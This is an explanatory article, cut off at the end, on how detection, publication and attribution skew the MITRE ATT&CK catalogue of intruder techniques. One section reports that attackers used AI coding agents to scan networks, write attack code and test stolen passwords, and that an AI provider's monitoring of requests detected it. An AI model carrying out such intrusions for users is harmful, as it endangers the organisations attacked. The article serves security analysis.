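# Reporting and visibility bias in MITRE ATT&amp;CK

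## What ATT&amp;CK is and where its contents come from

MITRE ATT&CK is a free public catalogue of what intruders do in computer networks, including how they get in, steal passwords, move between machines and carry data out. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains it and issues a new version about twice a year. MITRE draws mostly on threat reports, which are published accounts of an intrusion or an attacker, usually by a security company and sometimes by a government or research centre. Security teams use ATT&CK as a shared vocabulary, and many also use it to measure how well they defend a network. That measure is useful only to the extent that the attacks in the catalogue resemble those a particular defender will face, and MITRE can catalogue little beyond what somebody noticed and was willing to publish.

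### From a test network to a public catalogue

In 2010 MITRE set up FMX, a research environment inside a working part of its own corporate network. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the design paper for the catalogue, describes the exercises held there. The researchers assumed that an intruder had already got in. At intervals one team imitated the methods of known attackers while another searched for traces of them in telemetry, the data that computers and security products log automatically. The researchers judged success mainly by asking, "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" To answer this, they needed a list of documented behaviour, and the first version of that list, from September 2013, became ATT&CK.

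Limiting the catalogue to documented methods was sensible for its purpose, since people can't faithfully imitate methods that nobody has described. MITRE kept the limit as the audience grew. It released the catalogue in May 2015 with 96 techniques, then extended it to macOS, Linux and mobile phones in 2017, cloud services in 2019 and industrial control systems in 2020. The categories dealt mainly with the theft of information until 2019, when MITRE added one for sabotage and disruption after a rise in targeted ransomware and disk-wiping attacks.

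### How the entries fit together

Suppose an intruder controls one Windows computer and wants passwords that give access to others. In ATT&CK, this goal, credential access, is a tactic. A technique is a way of reaching a goal. One technique for credential access is OS Credential Dumping, which means copying stored passwords and similar secrets out of the operating system. Sub-techniques are narrower variants, one of which is reading the secrets from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. Mimikatz, a publicly available program that can do this, has a software entry. ATT&CK also has software entries for custom malware and for ordinary Windows utilities that intruders misuse.

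APT28 is a name that security companies use for a unit of Russian military intelligence. It has a group entry, which is a page listing the techniques and software that public reports tie to a named attacker. Strom and colleagues use APT28 to show how ATT&CK connects groups, software and techniques. The group used Mimikatz to dump credentials from LSASS memory. Such a statement, with a reference to its source report, describes a procedure, which is the specific way a named attacker carried out a technique in a reported case.

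Campaign entries organize the material by operation instead. MITRE defines a campaign as intrusion activity over a specific period with common targets and objectives. One example is the SolarWinds Compromise, in which APT29, a group that the US and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service, inserted malicious code into a routine update of a widely used software product. The campaign page links to the group page, and both link to techniques.

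The current release, version 20, came out on 13 October 2026. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), it contains 182 groups, 971 pieces of software and 61 campaigns. Most of the content concerns ordinary office and cloud networks, for which ATT&CK has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. The separate sections for mobile devices and industrial control systems have 78 techniques each.

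### What defenders do with it

ATT&CK is most often used to check coverage, the share of its techniques that a defender or product claims to detect or block. A security team marks the techniques its tools would catch and treats the rest as places to spend money. Buyers can compare products in the same way. MITRE also tests products against staged attacks. In December 2025, it released results from a round that addressed both financially motivated criminals and state-sponsored spies (MITRE, 2025).

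Teams can't fill every blank at once, so they rank techniques. A technique that appears on many group pages looks like a higher priority than one that appears on two. Teams then choose controls, and MITRE helps by linking techniques to 44 general countermeasures for office and cloud networks, such as dividing a network into segments. *How to model threats against a system* (Schechter, Ballard and colleagues, 2024) combines the catalogue with standard threat-modelling methods so that a team can work out the threats to one particular system.

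MITRE's own staff warn against reading too much into a coverage score. Strom and colleagues say that covering every technique is unrealistic, and that even a technique marked as covered may be only partly covered. Their example is ipconfig, a small Windows program that displays a computer's network settings and that intruders often run. A team that logs every use of ipconfig might mark the corresponding technique as covered, but an intruder can get the same details through a PowerShell command. The team has covered one procedure, and nobody can list all the others in advance. A team with a high score can therefore still miss other procedures for techniques it has marked as covered. The score also leaves out any technique missing from ATT&CK, because it is a percentage of the techniques MITRE has listed.

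### Four stages of selection

Selection bias occurs when the way cases enter a record favours some kinds of case over others. If a police force compiled a handbook of burglary methods from its own case files, smashed windows would appear often. A burglar who picks the lock, photographs some papers and locks up again on the way out might never appear, because the householder would notice nothing to report. Every page of the handbook could be accurate, and it would still give a false picture of burglary as a whole.

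An intrusion has a longer route into ATT&CK than a burglary has into a police file. Four things have to happen.

1. Someone detects it. A sensor has to pick up the activity, or an investigator has to find its traces. The distortion that arises here is visibility bias.
2. Someone publishes it. Strom and colleagues state flatly that "the vast majority of incidents discovered are not reported publicly". Reporting bias is the distortion that arises because investigators attribute and publish only some of what they detect.
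3. MITRE accepts the report, which depends on its rules for judging sources and on the hours its staff have. To readers who ask why a favourite group is missing, MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* reply that the team "can only get to so much".
4. An analyst maps the report to techniques, turning a narrative into catalogue entries. Whatever the report leaves vague or omits tends to drop out.

A recent case shows how an intrusion becomes an ATT&CK entry. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used commercial AI models to help break into 11 Mexican government organisations and a municipal water utility. According to SecurityWeek, Gambit Security uncovered the campaign and asked Dragos, a company that specialises in industrial systems, to assess the danger to the utility's controls. Dragos published its findings in *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*.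 In October 2026, MITRE added a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, almost certainly the same campaign. If Gambit had missed the intrusion, or the firms had kept it private to protect a client, ATT&CK would probably have no such entry.

How often a technique appears in ATT&CK thus depends on both how often attackers use it and how likely each use is to pass through all four stages. A noisy technique can look more common than a quiet one even if attackers use both equally often.

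ATT&amp;CK's list of techniques extends somewhat beyond recorded attacks, because MITRE also draws on public research into new methods that resemble what attackers commonly do. MITRE reasons that attackers tend to adopt such methods quickly, so it may list a technique before anyone has caught an attacker using it. The procedures and group pages, which people count when they rank techniques by use, don't draw on this research.

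### When an attacker needs a name

Attribution, the work of deciding who was behind an intrusion, matters for some parts of ATT&CK and not for others. A group page requires a named attacker, but the name need not identify a government or a person. Analysts only need to have linked enough activity together to give it a label. MITRE describes groups as clusters of activity that the security community tracks under a common name. Blue Mockingbird, for instance, is a cluster of intrusions that plant cryptocurrency-mining software.

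A technique entry has no such requirement. Strom and colleagues explain that reports on unnamed attackers can still justify a new technique or add detail to an existing one, usually as a reference in the technique's description. Campaign pages can also cover activity by unnamed attackers. Campaign C0015, for example, describes a five-day ransomware intrusion by unidentified attackers, and its procedures refer only to "threat actors".

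An operation that investigators detect and describe but cannot attribute may still add its techniques to the catalogue. However, it will not appear on any group page, so it will have no weight when a defender ranks techniques by the number of groups that use them. This ranking therefore underrepresents attackers who are good at avoiding attribution, even when their operations are detected.

### Biased relative to what?

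A record can only be biased relative to a reference population, the set of attacks it is compared with. That set could be all intrusions everywhere or only those that a particular hospital or laboratory faces. A kind of attacker is overrepresented if its share of the record is larger than its share of the reference population, and underrepresented if it is smaller.

Whether a record overrepresents or underrepresents a group depends on the reference population. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30 of every 100 attackers in a record are criminals. If criminals carry out 90 of every 100 intrusions worldwide, the record underrepresents them by a factor of three. The same record overrepresents them if the reference population is only the most ambitious government-run espionage operations, because criminals carry out none of those.

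Strom and colleagues describe ATT&CK's focus as advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled attackers who pursue chosen targets over long periods, with room for some financially motivated groups. The ransomware operations Akira and BlackByte have pages, as do Carbanak and Cobalt Group, which have stolen from banks, but many more of the groups listed have links to states. MITRE has been adding criminal groups, and its *Updates* (2024) lists better coverage of them among the main changes of October 2024. There may still be too few for a retailer worried about ransomware, while a company that expects to be targeted by a foreign intelligence service has less use for the ones that are there.

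### RAND's scale of attackers

The term "advanced" is too loose to define a reference population of attackers. RAND, an American research organisation, has a more exact scale that sorts operations into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5 (RAND, 2024). It developed the scale for companies that need to protect the weights of advanced AI models, the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same levels to the theft of research secrets.

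| Level | RAND's label | People and time | Budget for the one operation | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
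| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; or an insider with far fewer resources and significant access |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from a range of professions, including spies and specialists in physical operations, for a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
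| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people from the relevant professions, with experience and skills years ahead of anything public, for years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access on a state's scale, built up over decades, plus legal cover, interception of communications and other state resources |

Each row describes a rough upper limit, so a level includes operations that are about as capable as its description or less so. The levels are cumulative, and RAND treats them as points along a continuum. They rate operations, whereas ATT&CK's group pages describe attackers, and one intelligence service can work at both of the upper levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the top cyber-capable nations can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and they reserve OC5 for the few operations that matter most to the most capable states.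 Below, "top-tier state operation" means one at or near OC5.

On this scale, most of the criminal groups in ATT&CK belong around OC3, where RAND places many world-renowned criminal hackers. The state-linked groups rank higher, though not necessarily at the top, because RAND counts the operations of many leading state-sponsored groups as OC4. A page on such a group may describe its everyday work fairly but include nothing from the few operations on which its government spent the most money and care.

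## Which intrusions are detected

An intrusion is detected only if it leaves a trace somewhere that keeps records and someone examines those records before they disappear. Detection therefore depends on where the sensors run, how much the intruder does, whether the attack has obvious effects and how long the logs are kept. All four factors make quiet espionage hard to detect.

### Where the sensors run

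Companies monitor most of their computers with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. EDR runs on individual laptops and servers, logs which programs start and what they connect to, and raises an alert when activity looks hostile. It covers Windows computers far better than the rest of a network.

Counts of malware probably reflect this imbalance. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins for clients, came across 224 malware families (sets of programs that share much of their code) in its 2025 cases. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), about 64% of them worked only on Windows, 11% only on Linux and 4.5% only on macOS. Attackers write a lot of malware for Windows because offices run it, but investigators also find the most malware where they have the most data, and the counts don't show how much each effect contributes.

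Routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways usually can't run EDR. In a company blog post also titled *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's Kutscher (2026) describes espionage groups that deliberately target such devices. The devices have little storage, so investigators find few traces even when they know where to look. Many can also copy the traffic passing through them for troubleshooting, and an intruder can use this function to collect passwords without touching a workstation.

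Hypervisors, the programs that run many virtual computers on one physical machine, create a similar gap. They often run operating systems that standard EDR doesn't support, according to the executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). An intruder who controls a hypervisor can copy a virtual computer's disk and take the password database from the copy. The EDR inside the virtual computer doesn't record this because the copying happens outside it.

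Intrusions are even harder to detect on phones and in firmware. Android and iOS keep apps, including security apps, away from each other's data. In October 2026, MITRE rewrote its advice on detecting attacks on phones to allow for these limits. Firmware, the software built into a device's chips, runs beneath the operating system, where ordinary scans don't reach. The Equation group, an attacker that the Russian security company Kaspersky exposed in 2015, could hide code in the firmware of hard drives.

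### Noise, ransom notes and lost logs

If each action an intruder takes has an independent 1% chance of alerting someone, an intruder who takes 10 actions has about a 10% chance of being discovered, and one who takes 300 has about a 95% chance. Ransomware crews are closer to the second case because they map the network, copy files, destroy backups and encrypt hundreds of machines. A spy may want only one official's email, and Mandiant investigated several Chinese espionage cases in which the intruders targeted particular people or subjects.

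Spies also try to make each action less conspicuous. They log in with stolen passwords, so to a defender their logins look like a colleague's. They use administrative tools already on the machine, a practice called living off the land. They install little malware and delete what traces they can.

Ransomware attackers have to tell victims about the attack to get paid. Victims usually notice sabotage too, because their machines stop working. Espionage gives victims no comparable sign, because the spy copies files and leaves the originals in place. The spy also benefits from keeping the theft secret for as long as the information is useful.

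Logs can also expire before an intrusion is discovered. Many organisations keep them for 90 days, while intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that spies install on network equipment, went unnoticed for an average of 393 days in the cases Mandiant describes. On those figures, a typical victim has deleted the logs from roughly the first 300 days by the time it discovers the intruder. Investigators can then reconstruct recent activity but may never learn how the intruder got in. Some intruders also wipe logs. An intrusion can therefore enter ATT&CK without its earliest steps, which makes the catalogue's coverage of long espionage operations weakest at the point of entry.

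### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant's figures for 2025 come from more than 500,000 hours of investigations. The company measures dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before someone detects it. It also records whether victims found the evidence themselves or learned of the intrusion from an outsider, such as the police or a security company, or from the attacker, typically through a ransom note.

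| Mandiant's 2025 investigations | All cases | Ransomware | All except ransomware | Espionage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median dwell time | 14 days | 9 days | Not given | 122 days |
| Victim found it | 52% | 41% | 53% | Not given |
| Outsider told the victim | 34% | 15% | 37% | Not given |
| Attacker told the victim | 14% | 44% | 10% | Not given |
| Discovered within a week | 41.5% | 48.1% | 40.5% | Not given |
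| Undiscovered for over six months | 11.6% | 3.7% | 12.9% | Not given |

The median espionage case lasted more than 13 times as long as the median ransomware case. None of the ransomware intrusions went undiscovered for more than a year, while 7% of the others did. Outsiders also played a larger role in the non-ransomware cases, more than a third of which the victim learned about from somebody else. Across all cases, the median dwell time was 25 days when outsiders raised the alarm and 9 days when victims found the evidence themselves.

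In 2011 the median time to detect an intrusion was 416 days, and outsiders discovered 94% of intrusions. Both figures have since fallen sharply. Some of that improvement must be real, but the median also changes with the mix of cases. More ransomware cases lower it even if nobody gets better at detecting espionage. In 2025 the median rose from 11 days to 14. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities, another group with a median of 122 days.

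These figures include only intrusions that were discovered. If a spy broke into a ministry in 2025 and is still there undetected, the case isn't counted in the 122-day figure. The distortion could be very large. Imagine 100 espionage intrusions, of which defenders eventually discover 50. The median time to discovery for those 50 might be 122 days. For all 100, it would be at least as long as the slowest of the 50 discoveries, because the other 50 intrusions are never discovered. Nobody knows what share of espionage defenders miss, so nobody can correct the figures for it. The figures also come from organisations that called in Mandiant, which are unlikely to be typical of all victims.

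### Campaigns that became public

Academic studies of state-linked attackers usually start from published reports. Hagen's *The APT Paradox* gathered 74 publicly reported campaigns that were under way on 1 January 2024 or began by 1 July 2025, and kept 60 for analysis. Each had to involve an attacker with state backing or comparable ability, and show at least two of persistence, sophistication and specific targets. Russia accounts for 17 of the 60, China for 16, North Korea for 15 and Iran for 9. The other three campaigns fall into a catch-all category whose examples include criminal groups such as FIN7, which fit oddly in a study of state campaigns.

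Security vendors, which have commercial reasons to publish, disclosed most of the 60 campaigns. Joint government advisories and national incident-response teams were the next largest sources, and technology companies contributed a smaller share, but the paper gives no counts. Hagen infers that the public record is less complete where vendors have few customers, and says campaigns may go unreported in Africa, Latin America and Central Asia, and in industries that run old equipment. Only three campaigns in the sample began with living off the land, and Hagen suspects that such methods are more common than they appear.

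The inference is plausible, but 60 public campaigns can't confirm it. Testing it would require an independent count of attacks in places the vendors don't watch, and no such count exists. Publication is also an imperfect guide to detection. Hagen dates each campaign by its earliest public disclosure, so a vendor may be credited with detecting an intrusion that a victim or an intelligence agency noticed first but didn't disclose.

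*A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study covering 2014 to 2023. It used language models and text-matching software to extract details from 1,509 reports on state-linked and similar attackers. The study could establish how long the attack lasted from only 235 of the reports (15.6%). About half of those campaigns lasted 137 days or less.

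The 137 days and Mandiant's 122 measure different things, so their similarity does not show that the two sources agree. Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues count from the earliest known activity to the latest across a whole campaign, which may involve many victims, while Mandiant counts the days before detection at one organisation. If the start of a campaign has left no trace, the measured duration is shorter than the true one.

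The longest campaign in the ten-year data, Project Sauron, ran for 1,766 days from June 2011 to April 2016, and the study attributes it to a suspected American attacker. The shortest was the sabotage of the French broadcaster TV5Monde, whose channels were taken off the air in April 2015. The study records it as a one-day attack, but French investigators later found that the intruders had been inside the network since January, so the recorded duration covers only the visible disruption.

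### Three operations that came to light

SolarWinds is the best-known case of an operation that defenders nearly missed. Russian spies were inside the software maker's network by September 2019, and in March 2020 its customers began installing an update that carried their code. The code waited up to two weeks before contacting its operators, disguised its traffic as the product's own and checked for security tools. Up to 18,000 organisations received it, but the spies went further into only a small fraction of them. Nobody found the code until December 2020, about 15 months after the first known activity at SolarWinds and almost nine months after the update went out.

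FireEye, an American security company that then owned Mandiant, was among the victims of the SolarWinds compromise. It discovered the operation after its staff noticed that somebody had registered a second phone to an employee's account for approving logins, without the employee's knowledge. FireEye investigated, learned that intruders had stolen its hacking tools, and eventually traced the entry point to the SolarWinds update. The American Justice Department had spotted strange traffic from a server running the same product about six months earlier, but the investigation that followed didn't find the cause. The operation might have continued well into 2021 if the spies had left FireEye alone or got in without registering that phone.

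Kaspersky found Operation Triangulation on its own employees' iPhones. The attackers sent an invisible iMessage that took over the phone without any action by its owner, using four flaws that Apple didn't know about. The malware stayed only in memory, so restarting the phone removed it, but the attackers could then infect the phone again. The oldest traces date from 2019, so the operation went undetected for about four years.

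In early 2023, Kaspersky detected an intrusion on its employees' iPhones through suspicious connections on the Wi-Fi network that staff used for mobile devices. Nothing on the phones had revealed it. Because iOS doesn't let outsiders inspect a running phone, the analysts made backups of the devices and searched those for traces. The Wi-Fi monitoring would have recorded much less if the attacker had infected phones only while they were on a mobile operator's network, and a company that doesn't research malware would have been less likely to notice the intrusion. Kaspersky published its findings in June 2023 without saying who was responsible.

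Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, has broken into American power, water, transport and communications networks, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. It uses stolen passwords and built-in Windows tools, and routes its connections through hijacked home and small-office routers so that the traffic appears to come from nearby. Microsoft exposed the group in May 2023 and dated its activity to mid-2021, about two years earlier. In February 2024, American agencies reported that it had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

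Microsoft says its analysts found the group while investigating an intrusion at an American port, then traced the same activity to other networks, including telecommunications companies in Guam. If the group had stayed out of the port, or if the analysts had treated that intrusion as isolated, the others would have continued to look like routine administration. Microsoft could also look for the same behaviour across many customers, which no single utility could have done.

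In two of these three cases the attackers had broken into a security company, which is among the places where intruders are most likely to be noticed. Attackers who choose victims more cautiously will meet such capable defenders less often. All three operations are also known only because they were detected, so they give a minimum for how long a capable state can remain undetected. They provide no evidence about operations in which no phone, Wi-Fi log or port exposed the attackers.

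### An AI company as a sensor

Until recently, nearly all the sensors that mattered for detecting intrusions were in victims' networks or in security products. The AI-assisted campaigns that MITRE added to ATT&CK in 2026 were discovered in other ways, one of which relied on a new kind of sensor.

In September 2025 a group, probably Chinese, that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. The agent scanned networks, wrote attack code, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it collected, with little human involvement. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026), only Anthropic's monitoring of requests to its models detected the activity.

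That November, Anthropic described the operation in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, and MITRE added a campaign page to ATT&CK in version 19, released in April 2026. The page, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, all based on Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the file fingerprints and network addresses that other defenders can search for in their own logs. Check Point Research notes that independent researchers disputed the account for this reason.

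Gambit Security found the breach of Mexican government organisations, which MITRE added in version 20, while testing new ways to hunt for intruders, according to VentureBeat. Expert Insights reports in *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government Records* that the attacker had left conversations with Claude publicly accessible online. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* says that Gambit recovered a large collection of material from the operation in late February 2026. Investigators therefore had the attacker's own records, because of a careless mistake that a well-run intelligence service would be much less likely to make.

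The new source of evidence has already affected the list of techniques. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), by Guru, Moix and Klein, who investigate misuse for Anthropic, compares a year of cases with ATT&CK. In a related announcement, Anthropic complained that ATT&CK still had no techniques for much of what set the most dangerous users apart, such as letting a model decide the next step and carry it out unaided. In version 20, MITRE added techniques that focus on AI or are enabled by it.

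AI-assisted campaigns appear in the 2026 version of ATT&CK but not in the 2025 version. Attackers did start to use AI tools more, but an AI company also started looking for this activity and publishing what it found, and the catalogue can't show how much of the change is due to each. This monitoring only covers attackers who send their requests to a company that monitors them, so it misses a state that runs a downloadable model on its own computers.

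## Which detected intrusions are attributed and published

The victim of a detected intrusion usually knows about it, as do any security company it has hired and sometimes a government agency. The public learns the details only if one of them writes an account and the others don't prevent its publication. Of the three, only security companies regularly profit from publishing.

### Victims and their lawyers

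A victim that announces a break-in risks lawsuits, questions from regulators and lost customers, and gains little unless the attack is already obvious. In the United States, lawyers often direct the investigation so that legal privilege keeps the findings confidential. Hagen found no sign that victims had disclosed any of the 60 state-linked campaigns themselves, and suggests that they either can't detect such attackers or fear the consequences of disclosure. Better sensors would help only with detection.

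Disclosure laws make companies reveal some information, but rarely the kind that ATT&CK uses. Since December 2023, most companies listed in the United States have had to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding it matters to investors. They must describe its nature and likely effect on the business, but they can leave out technical details that would hinder their response. Most breach-notification laws protect personal data, so a spy who copies only a product design may not trigger them.

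The European Union requires many important organisations to report serious incidents to national authorities, but outsiders see mainly totals. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes charts of the sectors affected, the number of users and the duration, which do not give enough detail to fill in an ATT&CK page. The charts are also hard to interpret. CERT.at (2026), Austria's incident-response team, pointed out that the first eight years contain only incidents in a sector labelled "other", and suspects that the charts mix reports made under different laws.

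### Free reports as advertising

Security companies sell protection services and detailed private reports, and they publish some findings for free. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, argue that the free reports exist mainly to advertise the paid services and reports. Buyers can't easily judge how good a security product is, so companies use detailed accounts of dramatic intrusions to demonstrate their skill. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then a researcher at Kaspersky, called the intended result a "PR-coup".

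Maschmeyer and colleagues argue that security companies prefer to publish cases with an unusual method, a prominent victim and a notorious attacker, ideally from a country that their customers already regard as an adversary. A researcher at a well-known firm told them that a public report needs "something unique", such as a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. That was their only formal interview, and they based the rest of the argument on public statements and earlier research. If they are right, companies have little reason to report on an attacker who repeats a familiar method on another victim, and ATT&CK's procedures overrepresent whatever was new at the time.

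Security companies also have reasons not to publish what they find. A client may forbid it, publishing would show attackers which of their tools investigators have found, and subscribers pay for information that others don't have. Lab52's *Exploiting APT data for fun and (no) profit* (2020) includes a Kaspersky note about DustSquad, a Russian-speaking group that spies on diplomats in Central Asia. By the time Kaspersky published a blog post on one of the group's malicious programs, it had sent its customers private reports on four campaigns. The post mentioned those reports but didn't disclose their contents.

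### Governments that would rather watch

An agency that discovers a foreign spy in a network can warn other victims or stay quiet and learn what the spy is after. A public warning may reveal how the agency found out, perhaps through an informant or an intercepted message. Hagen found that companies typically published within 30 to 90 days of discovering a campaign, while governments took longer. He suggests governments may be weighing the intelligence they would gain by waiting against what they would lose by publishing.

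Naming a foreign government is also a diplomatic act, and some governments put it off for years. In July 2026 the EU formally blamed Turla, a Russian espionage group, for an attack on Austria's foreign ministry in 2019 and 2020, and Austria summoned the Russian ambassador, according to CERT-EU, the response team for EU institutions. Allies can also differ on whether to publicly assign blame for the same attack. Earlier that year, attackers broke into the Signal accounts of senior German politicians. *Cyber Conflict Briefing* (Zettl-Schabath, Rottinger et al., 2026) notes that Dutch intelligence agencies blamed Russia for the campaign, while the German government had not officially done so.

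The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by the University of Heidelberg, records politically significant incidents and public statements about who was responsible. According to its *Attribution Tracker*, most attributions come within four months of the start of an incident, though some take 50 months or longer. Those figures leave out incidents that nobody has attributed yet, so they understate the typical wait.

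Governments publish technical details when they want defenders to act. In April 2026 a British advisory described how APT28 had been hijacking routers since 2024 to collect passwords, and American authorities shut down the US part of the router network. An agency that is about to disrupt an operation has less to lose by describing it. Operations that agencies prefer to keep watching stay unpublished, at least for now.

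### What 700 threat reports covered

Maschmeyer and colleagues tested their argument on 700 public reports about targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018. Companies wrote 629, and the other 71 came from independent centres such as Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto unit that investigates attacks on activists and journalists. The researchers recorded whether and how prominently each report discussed an attack on civil society, where the victims were, which state it blamed and whether it tracked commercial spyware.

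Only 82 of the company reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society. It was the main subject of 22 and a secondary subject of 30, and the other 30 mentioned it in passing. Just eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although Citizen Lab had found spyware servers in 12 countries in 2012 and in 51 by 2018. Apart from three cases in Egypt, the company reports showed no attacks on civil society in Africa or South America, while independent centres recorded 12 in Africa and six in South and Central America.

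The two kinds of publisher also blamed different states for attacks on civil society.

| State blamed for attacks on civil society | Company reports | Independent centres |
|---|---|---|
| China, Russia or Iran | 35 (China 18, Russia 11, Iran 6) | 6 |
| Other states | 5 (Vietnam 3, North Korea 1, Lebanon 1) | 11 (Ethiopia 3, Mexico 3, and one each for Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain) |

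China, Russia and Iran account for 88% of the attributed attacks in the company reports and 35% in the independent ones. The numbers are small, and the independent centres are also biased, because they look for attacks on activists and for the customers of spyware firms. The comparison shows that companies left out attacks that others could find, but not how many. The 13% does not prove underreporting by itself, because nobody knows what share of all targeted attacks are against civil society.

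Three case studies give more direct evidence of what companies choose to report. One covers Tainted Leaks, in which attackers stole emails from David Satter, a journalist critical of the Kremlin, and released them with false passages inserted. Citizen Lab found circumstantial evidence pointing to APT28. Civil society made up 21% of the targets in the wider phishing campaign, and governments made up 24%. Yet of the 57 company reports on APT28, only 15 mentioned civil society and two gave it priority. Nine mentioned the simple password phishing the campaign relied on, and none described the doctoring of leaked documents.

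Spying on a Budget was a phishing campaign against Tibetan activists that ran from early 2016 to mid-2017. Citizen Lab estimated that it cost about $1,000 in total. No company reported on the campaign before or after Citizen Lab did. Six months later, Recorded Future, an American threat-intelligence company, published a report on the same attacker, whose methods had become more sophisticated by then.

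A group called Tropic Trooper ran Familiar Feeling, another campaign against Tibetans. Five company reports covered the group, and none mentioned civil society. Analysts at the consultancy PwC cited Citizen Lab's earlier research on the group but not its Tibetan targets. The security company Trend Micro listed a web address containing the word "tibetnews" among the group's infrastructure but didn't discuss it. These omissions are the best evidence in the study, because the analysts had the relevant information. However, there are few of them, and an analyst could overlook one address in a long list.

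Deibert directs Citizen Lab, and all three cases started from its reports, so the study isn't a neutral audit. The study acknowledges that its data can't establish why companies omitted particular attacks. It also had no general measure of sophistication, so it could show a preference for advanced attacks only through the case studies. Even so, the pattern fits earlier experience. In *Eliminating a Blind Spot* (2018), Maschmeyer recalls that the 2009 Aurora campaign is famous for the theft of Google's source code, but few people remember that its other main target was the Tibetan community.

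### Famous groups and missing operations

Companies like to write threat reports about state attackers, especially when the victim is important and the method is new. These reports can still underrepresent state attackers, because espionage is hard to detect and companies can choose only from the operations that somebody has detected.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that defenders detect 50% of a state's routine operations and companies publish on 20% of those detected. The public then learns of 10 in every 100. Suppose also that defenders detect only 2% of the same state's most careful operations, but companies find these so interesting that they publish on 80% of those detected. The public then learns of fewer than 2 in every 100. The careful operations are underrepresented whenever the detection rates differ by a larger factor than the publication rates.

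The number of reports on a group is a poor guide to how much of its work is known. In ten years of reports, Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues found that a few attackers, including North Korea's Lazarus and Russia's APT28 and APT29, accounted for a large share of the activity. Lab52 found that APT28 had the most references (69) in a public list of attackers kept by Thailand's response team, ThaiCERT, followed by Lazarus (58).

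Once analysts can recognise a group's malware and servers, they find more of its operations and write more reports, which make the group easier still to recognise. If the intelligence service behind the group builds new tools for one important target, analysts may discover that operation without linking it to the group, or may never discover it.

### From a cluster to a culprit

Analysts first link intrusions that share malware, servers or victims into a cluster, and later merge it with a known group if the evidence allows. Many clusters are never merged. Companies connected 49% of the 629 reports to a particular state with reasonable confidence. According to Zettl-Schabath and colleagues, about 56% of the 162 incidents that EuRepoC added in the second quarter of 2026 had an attributed attacker.

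Some attackers identify themselves. Ransomware groups give their names when they demand payment, and Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp (2026) found in *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* that 23 of the 41 ransomware attacks they counted in EU countries had a publicly named group behind them. Political attackers may also want credit. Iran led EuRepoC's list of attributed states for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, with 13 incidents. More than half of those linked to its government came from Handala Hack, a group that often announces its attacks on Telegram. EuRepoC records an incident only when there is proof of a breach, but the announcements make Iranian activity much easier to find than espionage by an intelligence service that stays silent.

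State groups can also disguise their operations as criminal attacks. Rottinger and colleagues report that Chinese state-linked groups may be using ransomware as cover, and researchers have linked operations that used the Chaos ransomware to MuddyWater, an Iranian state group. Public reports probably describe some state operations as ordinary crime.

Attacker names cause further problems. *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador, 2025) collected 3,287 of them from catalogues linked to 13,371 reports, and joined two names whenever a catalogue listed one as an alias of the other. This produced 977 clusters, of which 62% contained only one name and 2% contained 15 or more. The attackers with the most reports also tended to have the most names. The largest cluster contained 520 names associated with China's army, which is too many for one attacker and shows how a few mistaken aliases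 can link separate groups.

Analysts first treated everyone who used the Winnti malware as a single group, then discovered that several attackers shared it. This kind of error can credit a group with techniques it never used. Giving one attacker two identities can make it look as if two groups had adopted the same techniques. Roa and colleagues doubt that companies can agree on common names until they share the telemetry behind those names, which is private and often sensitive.

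Analysts disagree about attribution even in prominent cases. After the December 2025 attack on Poland's energy system, the country's response team, CERT Polska, saw a strong resemblance to the infrastructure of Static Tundra, a group that American authorities link to Russia's domestic security service, the FSB. EuRepoC (2026) notes that the security companies ESET and Dragos instead blamed Sandworm, which belongs to Russian military intelligence. The choice determines which group's ATT&CK page would gain the techniques, though it doesn't affect a count of attacks by country.

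### Why the same four countries

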